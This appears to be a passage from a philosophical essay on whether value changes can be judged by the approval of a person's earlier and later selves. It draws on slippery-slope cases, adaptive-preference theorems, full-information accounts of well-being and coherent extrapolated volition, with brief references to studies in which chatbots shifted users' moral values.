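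In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to institutions such as markets and regulators. They want AI systems to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. They point out that if a system records only what people prefer, society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift. A system that also recorded people's reasons might be able to show why the change was an improvement. But they describe models of this kind as "still mostly theoretical".

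Applying their distinction requires deciding what counts as manipulation, much as tests based on hypothetical approval require deciding what counts as an error. The criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, show how difficult this is. The study looks for conversations that distort users' values, but does not count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. Reflection is part of the process, but the feeling of authenticity is the changed self's verdict, and successful manipulation could produce it too.

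### Can a fair process lead anywhere?

Someone who approves only a process takes a risk on where it will lead. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which one condition aimed to make participants' moral judgements stricter and another more lenient. The shifts lasted 14 days. A participant who had approved beforehand of discussing moral questions with a chatbot would have given the same approval in either condition.

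Judging the process is riskiest when values change for the worse. Suppose a boy signs on to a slave ship and would be horrified to become a brutal mate. A test of results protects him, but a test of process might not if he chose to go to sea, could have left after any voyage, and became cruel gradually by working among cruel men. As a mate, he might say that the sea had made a man of him and that he was glad he went.

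We could let the prior self exclude some results, so that the boy agrees to go to sea only if it does not make him cruel. But then Ellis could have agreed to attend the meetings on the condition that they did not make him an integrationist. Letting prior selves exclude results gives them back the power to block moral progress, while forbidding it removes much of the test's protection against moral decline. This is the most serious problem with judging the process, and it remains even if everyone agrees which processes are fair.

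The power to stop does not solve the problem, because people have to want to use it. Suppose Finley watches jazz videos for half an hour a day and would stop if this exceeded an hour. Each week the system adds 15 minutes to Finley's daily viewing, but Finley's growing enthusiasm raises their limit by 20 minutes. After 26 weeks they are watching for seven hours a day, their limit is nearly ten, and they have never wanted to stop. A limit that Finley fixed at the start would have ended this in the third week. But if Daniel had fixed a limit on how many dull concerts he would sit through, he might never have come to love jazz.

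Ammann can reply that legitimate changes need not be good ones. On this view, a test of process can show whether anyone wronged the person by changing them, but we still have to argue about whether their new values are better. This is consistent, but it means the boy's change could be legitimate.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

The two selves may also disagree about the process. Brenda, the atheist who found God through Michelangelo's *Pietà*, might have said before her trip that being moved by a sculpture is no way to decide whether God exists. Afterwards, she might say that relying on arguments had kept her from seeing the truth. Someone who leaves a cult may decide that what they used to call loving guidance was manipulation. Deep value changes are especially likely to cause such disagreements, because they can change whom people trust and what they count as a good reason.

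Even so, the prior and changed selves probably agree about processes more often than about results. Both before and after the meetings, Ellis could have thought it fair to let everyone speak, though his opinion of much of what they said would have changed. The Crow kept their trust in dreams while their idea of courage changed.

A changed self may also approve of a process only because it likes the result. We can check this by asking whether it would approve of the same process with a different outcome. Would Elsa accept drugs and coercion if a rival cult used them to make people hate jazz? If not, her approval of the method depends on her love of jazz and is weak evidence that the method was fair. Finley could ask whether they would have been happy if the system had drawn them into online gambling in the same way.

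The prior self needs the same check. Ellis agreed to attend the meetings, but he may have expected only to defend his side. If so, he had approved of a public debate but not as a way to change his own mind, and his change might fail even a test of process.

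## Do small steps or better-informed selves solve the problem?

One possible repair is to apply the two-sided test to each small step instead of to the whole change. In 1970, C. P. Ellis might at least have agreed to become slightly less hostile to his Black neighbours. Another is to test the whole change but seek approval from an improved version of the person, who reasons well and knows the relevant facts. Ellis might have approved beforehand if he had known what he would learn at the meetings.

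### One step at a time

Suppose we could measure how much people care about those outside their own group on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose also that everyone accepts a change of up to one unit, both before and after it happens, and rejects anything larger. Ellis starts at 1 and ends at 9. At 1, he rejects the whole eight-unit change. But he accepts a move to 2, and once there he approves of that move and accepts another to 3, and so on. He reaches 9 in eight steps, each of which passes the test on both sides.

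Suppose the boy who signs on to a slave ship starts at 8. He accepts a move to 7, then to 6, and after seven steps he is at 1, a brutal mate who would have horrified him when he first went to sea. The rule treats the two changes alike, because someone at 5 would accept a move to 4 as readily as a move to 6. The direction of change therefore depends on who or what supplies the steps.

Smaller steps do not help. If people accept only a tenth of a unit at a time, Ellis needs 80 steps and the boy needs 70, but both still arrive. The chain breaks only if some self refuses to move further.

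The repair also helps only with changes that can be made in small steps. Adopting a child can't be, so Happy Parent still fails, and so presumably does Brenda's sudden conversion in front of the *Pietà*. But manipulators can often proceed gradually. The group that taught the lonely student to value obedience could have asked her every week whether she was happy to go a little further, and if she had agreed each time, a stepwise test would have accepted the change.

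### Gandhi and the pills

Ullmann-Margalit's drifters do not notice where their steps are leading, but people can also take such steps knowing where they lead. In Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, but this one would leave him with 99 per cent of his reluctance, so he would hardly be dangerous, and he could give the money to charity.

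On reflection, Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance to murder, so he minds losing more of it slightly less. If he is comfortable losing another five percentage points each time, then after twenty rounds of five pills he will have 100 million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

Whether the pills pass a two-sided test depends on what counts as approval. Gandhi approves of the bargain, but he presumably would not choose to become less peaceful if nobody paid him. Like the man who put up with becoming boring to have a child, he accepts the change in his values for the sake of something else. If the test requires him to endorse the change itself, he will refuse the first pill. If acceptance is enough, anyone with enough money can pay him to give up his pacifism one pill at a time.

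But forbidding even the first pill seems excessive, since one pill probably wouldn't change how Gandhi behaves. Alexander recommends a fence, an arbitrary line that Gandhi chooses in advance and commits to defending. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He needs to bind himself because once he is at 95 per cent, he will want to move the fence to 90.

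The fence works because it measures every step from Gandhi's original values instead of his latest ones. In effect, it tests the whole change again, but allows small changes. On the ten-point scale, a fence two units from the start would stop the boy at 6, but it would also stop Ellis at 3. The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. Gandhi's pacifism presumably developed in stages, and a fence put up early enough might have kept him from becoming a pacifist.

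### When approved steps run in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker is more hopeful about chains of small steps in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He considers people whose preferences depend on what they are used to. Such a person may prefer A when used to A and B when used to B, which doesn't show which is better. But there may be a series of changes from A to B, each an improvement by the preferences the person has at the time, and no such series from B to A. Von Weizsäcker thinks we could then call B better in a certain sense, even though the person would have refused to move directly from A to B.

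This works only if a series of improvements cannot return to where it started. He gives an abstract example with three options in which the series does return. Here the options are places to live.

| Where a woman lives now | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| City | Suburb, city, countryside |
| Suburb | Countryside, suburb, city |
| Countryside | City, countryside, suburb |

She lives in the city but prefers the suburb, so she moves there. After the move she still prefers the suburb to the city, but now she likes the countryside even better. She moves again and is glad she did, until she starts to long for the city. She moves back, and prefers the city to the countryside. She approved of each move both before and after making it, yet she has paid for three moves and is back where she started.

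Von Weizsäcker proves that such circles cannot occur under certain conditions. The main one is that preferences are "adaptive", meaning that if someone who is used to Berlin prefers Paris, they will still prefer Paris once they are used to living there. Elster uses the term more narrowly. The woman's preferences meet this condition, so it does not rule out circles by itself. Von Weizsäcker also assumes that options vary continuously, like amounts of food and clothing, that people prefer more of everything to less, and that their different preferences fit together in fairly regular ways.

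He also proves a converse. If no series of improvements leads back to where it started, and what someone eventually buys on a given budget does not depend on their initial tastes, then a single fixed ranking underlies their changing preferences. A series of improvements leads from one option to another if and only if the second is higher in this ranking.

A simplified version of the first proof shows why circles disappear. Suppose we can put all the selves' ratings on a common scale, and people value any way of life most once they are used to it. Someone used to life in Berlin rates it at 5 and moves to Paris because they rate it at 6. As they get used to Paris, their rating of it rises to 7, so they will leave only for a life they rate above 7. The rating of the life they are living goes up with each move, so they can never return to Berlin, which they rate at 5 at most. Von Weizsäcker's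 general proof does not need a common scale.

These theorems are about goods, and they do not obviously apply to values. A person can have more of both food and clothing, but can hardly give more priority to both obedience and independence. And even if a chain cannot run in a circle, it may still lead in a bad direction. The economist Christoph Vanberg points out in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* that people also form drinking and smoking habits in this way.

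Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose a series of improvements over staying as they are, even if they know their preferences will change along the way. If so, the first self approves of the series even though it would refuse to go straight to the end. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but less so for a future alcoholic. He also worries that a government could decide that the end of the series is truly better and force people to go straight there, as parents force a child to practise. The government would then be using the approval people might have given to each step as an excuse to act without their approval.

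### Trials that nobody wants to end

Being able to undo the steps might help. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, recommends small, reversible steps to people who lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected bad results. His examples are Jane, who lives with Robert before deciding whether to marry him, and Marilyn, who goes to night school to find out whether law really interests her.

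Trials like these are a good way to discover unpleasant surprises. If Marilyn finds contract law tedious, she can leave, having lost only a few evenings. But suppose she used to care most about painting, and night school gradually makes her care more about winning arguments. She could go back to painting at any time, but she no longer wants to. We should expect this on von Weizsäcker's theory, in which people who prefer a new situation enough to move to it prefer it at least as firmly once they have settled in.

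The freedom to go back therefore protects people mainly from changes they come to regret, which the changed self's half of the two-sided test already blocks. That freedom does little about changes that produce their own approval, which is also why the power to redirect the process helped Finley so little.

A better trial would allow time for the old values to return. Marilyn could agree in advance to spend the summer painting before she decides whether to take a law degree. If her old enthusiasm returns, she will have felt drawn to both lives within a few months. The lonely student might learn even more from a month at home, and a manipulative group would have good reason to discourage it. A very short break would be enough for Bob, who loses interest in conspiracy theories as soon as the videos stop.

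However, a break reveals only those values that fade when the influence stops. The mate's cruelty might easily last through a month ashore. Breaks can also end changes that are worth completing. Someone who still has to pinch herself to stay awake at concerts may give up on classical music during a month off.

### Asking a better-informed self

Philosophers have used idealised selves mainly to explain what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. According to full-information accounts, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. People ordinarily do something similar. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives the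 example of asking what we would think if some emotion or bias were not blinding us.

If a two-sided test consults this informed self instead of the actual prior self, some refusals will turn into approvals. Ellis's refusal rested partly on false beliefs about Black people and on his trust in councillors who were using him. Without these mistakes, he might have approved of becoming an integrationist. Consulting the informed self can also make the test stricter. The student might turn down her vows if she knew what the group's leaders said about her in private.

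An informed self may have very different interests from the actual one. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the day on a hard problem is a poor guide to what would be good for the labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser and asking what it would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's situation.

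Shemmer replies that the adviser needs a standard for adapting its own wishes to somebody so different. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the labourer, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is. This circularity is less damaging for a two-sided test, which does not have to define a good life. But the labourer's own values would no longer be the only basis for the earlier verdict.

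### Nobody can live every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that appealing to a fully informed self is unworkable, and Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion a year later. Both object that no single self could have all the information it needs. Sobel writes, in a passage quoted by Villiger (2024), that we may be vividly aware of the facts and still be "dead to the import" that an experience later reveals. An informed self would therefore have to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. Shemmer's summary of the problem is that this self would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once.

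Norlin's 1995 review of Rosati's article contrasts comparing lives with comparing ice cream flavours. We can taste liquorice and peach and then compare them, because eating one does not change our tastes. But it takes a certain sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. In Happy Parent, the adviser would have to feel both a parent's overwhelming love for the child and the contentment of someone who has never wanted one.

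Having the adviser live the two lives one after the other does not solve the problem. If it remembers the first life, it cannot experience the second as someone who had known nothing else would. If it forgets the first life, it cannot compare the two. If all its memories return at the end, it may have a different verdict from each life and no obvious way to combine them, which is the problem Pettigrew's weights were meant to solve.

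Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. This weaker standard is enough for the woman with the sweetheart, who could find out that they are incompatible without living through the marriage. It helps less when each life looks good to the person living it. The hesitant man already knew that he would become boring and be happy, but knowing this did not make him approve.

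### Learning that changes the learner

Rosati also objects that information may change what people care about, leaving them as they are now with no reason to follow their informed self's advice. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathise with the friends to understand the discomfort she causes. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what her informed self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

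In a two-sided test, fully informing the prior self may also mean that its approval is no longer independent of the change. To inform Newton fully in 1754, we would have to make him feel what the people below his deck were feeling. He would then very probably approve of becoming an abolitionist, but only because he had already gone most of the way. Self-ratification would then affect the prior self's verdict as well as the later one.

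Vivid information can also change people for the worse. Someone who knew exactly how good heroin feels might want it more than they do now. The student might approve of her vows if she could feel in advance how peaceful it is to let others decide everything. Idealisation allows Newton's change, but it also allows any change that captivates people once they know what it is like.

Shemmer imagines an informed self who has a religious conversion that the evidence allows but does not require, and who then wants the actual self to convert too. He proposes that an informed self should give only advice that it could, in principle, justify to someone the actual self reasonably trusts. This rule would probably exclude the convert's advice, but whether it allows Ellis's change depends on whom he could reasonably trust. In 1970 he trusted other Klansmen, and we would have to judge his outlook from outside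 it to call that trust unreasonable.

Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information accounts against Rosati by counting people's ideals among their existing motives. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, her empathetic adviser is helping her become what she already wants to be. This is a good reply for people who hope to improve in the way the adviser recommends, but it does not help with Ellis, whose ideals at the time included loyalty to the Klan.

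### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies idealisation to humanity as a whole. He proposes that a powerful AI should be guided by what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would work out these wishes in the way we would want, and follow them where they agree.

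A definition based on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer could allow many changes that they would now refuse. The Romans whom Soares describes would have voted to keep slavery, but they might have rejected it with more knowledge and thought. However, the definition covers only the prior self's half of a two-sided test, because it does not require people to approve of the results once they live with them.

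Some critics doubt that people's idealised wishes would agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated world, could eventually die out. It is hard to say what either would want after learning everything the other knows.

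Another essay, called *CEV* after the proposal's initials, argues that agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate. People differ more in their distant ideals than in their views on immediate, practical matters, and the clause about the people we wish we were draws on those ideals. The essay suggests first finding out what humanity collectively wants, then extrapolating from that. This would keep the result closer to what people now accept, but if the Romans had done it, their shared starting point would have included slavery.

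Extrapolation can also become a chain of small steps, because each improved self may have new ideas about who it wants to become. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this in 2013 with a story about a man who wants to be more altruistic. His next self extends his altruism to animals, and later selves extend it to all living things and then to everything that exists. The last self decides to destroy all life, because living things keep damaging one another and the rocks. As with Gandhi, each self was happy to take the next step, but the steps led to an appalling result.

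Defenders can reply that extrapolation need not be perfect if an AI system uses it only as evidence of what people value. The system could also extrapolate several versions of each person, from different starting points and along different paths, and let them vote, so that one runaway version couldn't decide everything. But the designers would have to choose which versions get a vote, and a manipulator who had already shaped the person could influence most of those versions.

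### Principles for every possible self

Marcus Arvan looks for principles that all of a person's possible selves could rationally endorse, rather than consulting one idealised self, and finds only principles of fairness. A principle fails if even one self rejects it, so fewer principles pass as more selves have to agree. If each possible self has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a principle, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept it is about 60 per cent for ten selves and less than 1 per cent for a hundred. One person's possible selves probably resemble each other, so the real odds are better than this.

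If we count the selves' actual opinions, it is hard to find a substantive principle that passes the test. A rule against causing needless suffering fails for anyone who could become the brutal mate. Even the modest principle of staying free to change one's mind fails for the student, who would reject it after taking her vows. Fairness also fails for Ellis, whose earlier self did not want Black and white children treated alike.

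Arvan can answer that his concern is what the selves could rationally endorse, not what they happen to like. Even greedy people have a reason to cut a cake evenly if they do not know which slice they will get. Someone who does not know which self they will become has a similar reason to accept terms that every possible self could tolerate.

This argument works best for fairness between a person's own selves. It gives Ellis a reason not to ruin the life of the man he might become, but less clearly a reason to be fair to Atwater's children. One possible Ellis would insist on fairness to them, and another would insist on segregation. Excluding the segregationist as irrational would let our view of what is rational decide the result. The argument also depends on uncertainty about which self one will become, and the mate already knows which self he has become.

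If fairness does survive, it would support Ellis's change despite his refusal, since the change made him fairer. But people can disagree about what fairness requires, and a manipulator can exploit this. For example, the group could tell the student that obedience is a fair return for a year of friendship. Fairness may also leave the original problem unsolved, since the would-be parent could consider both possible selves fairly and still not know whether to adopt.
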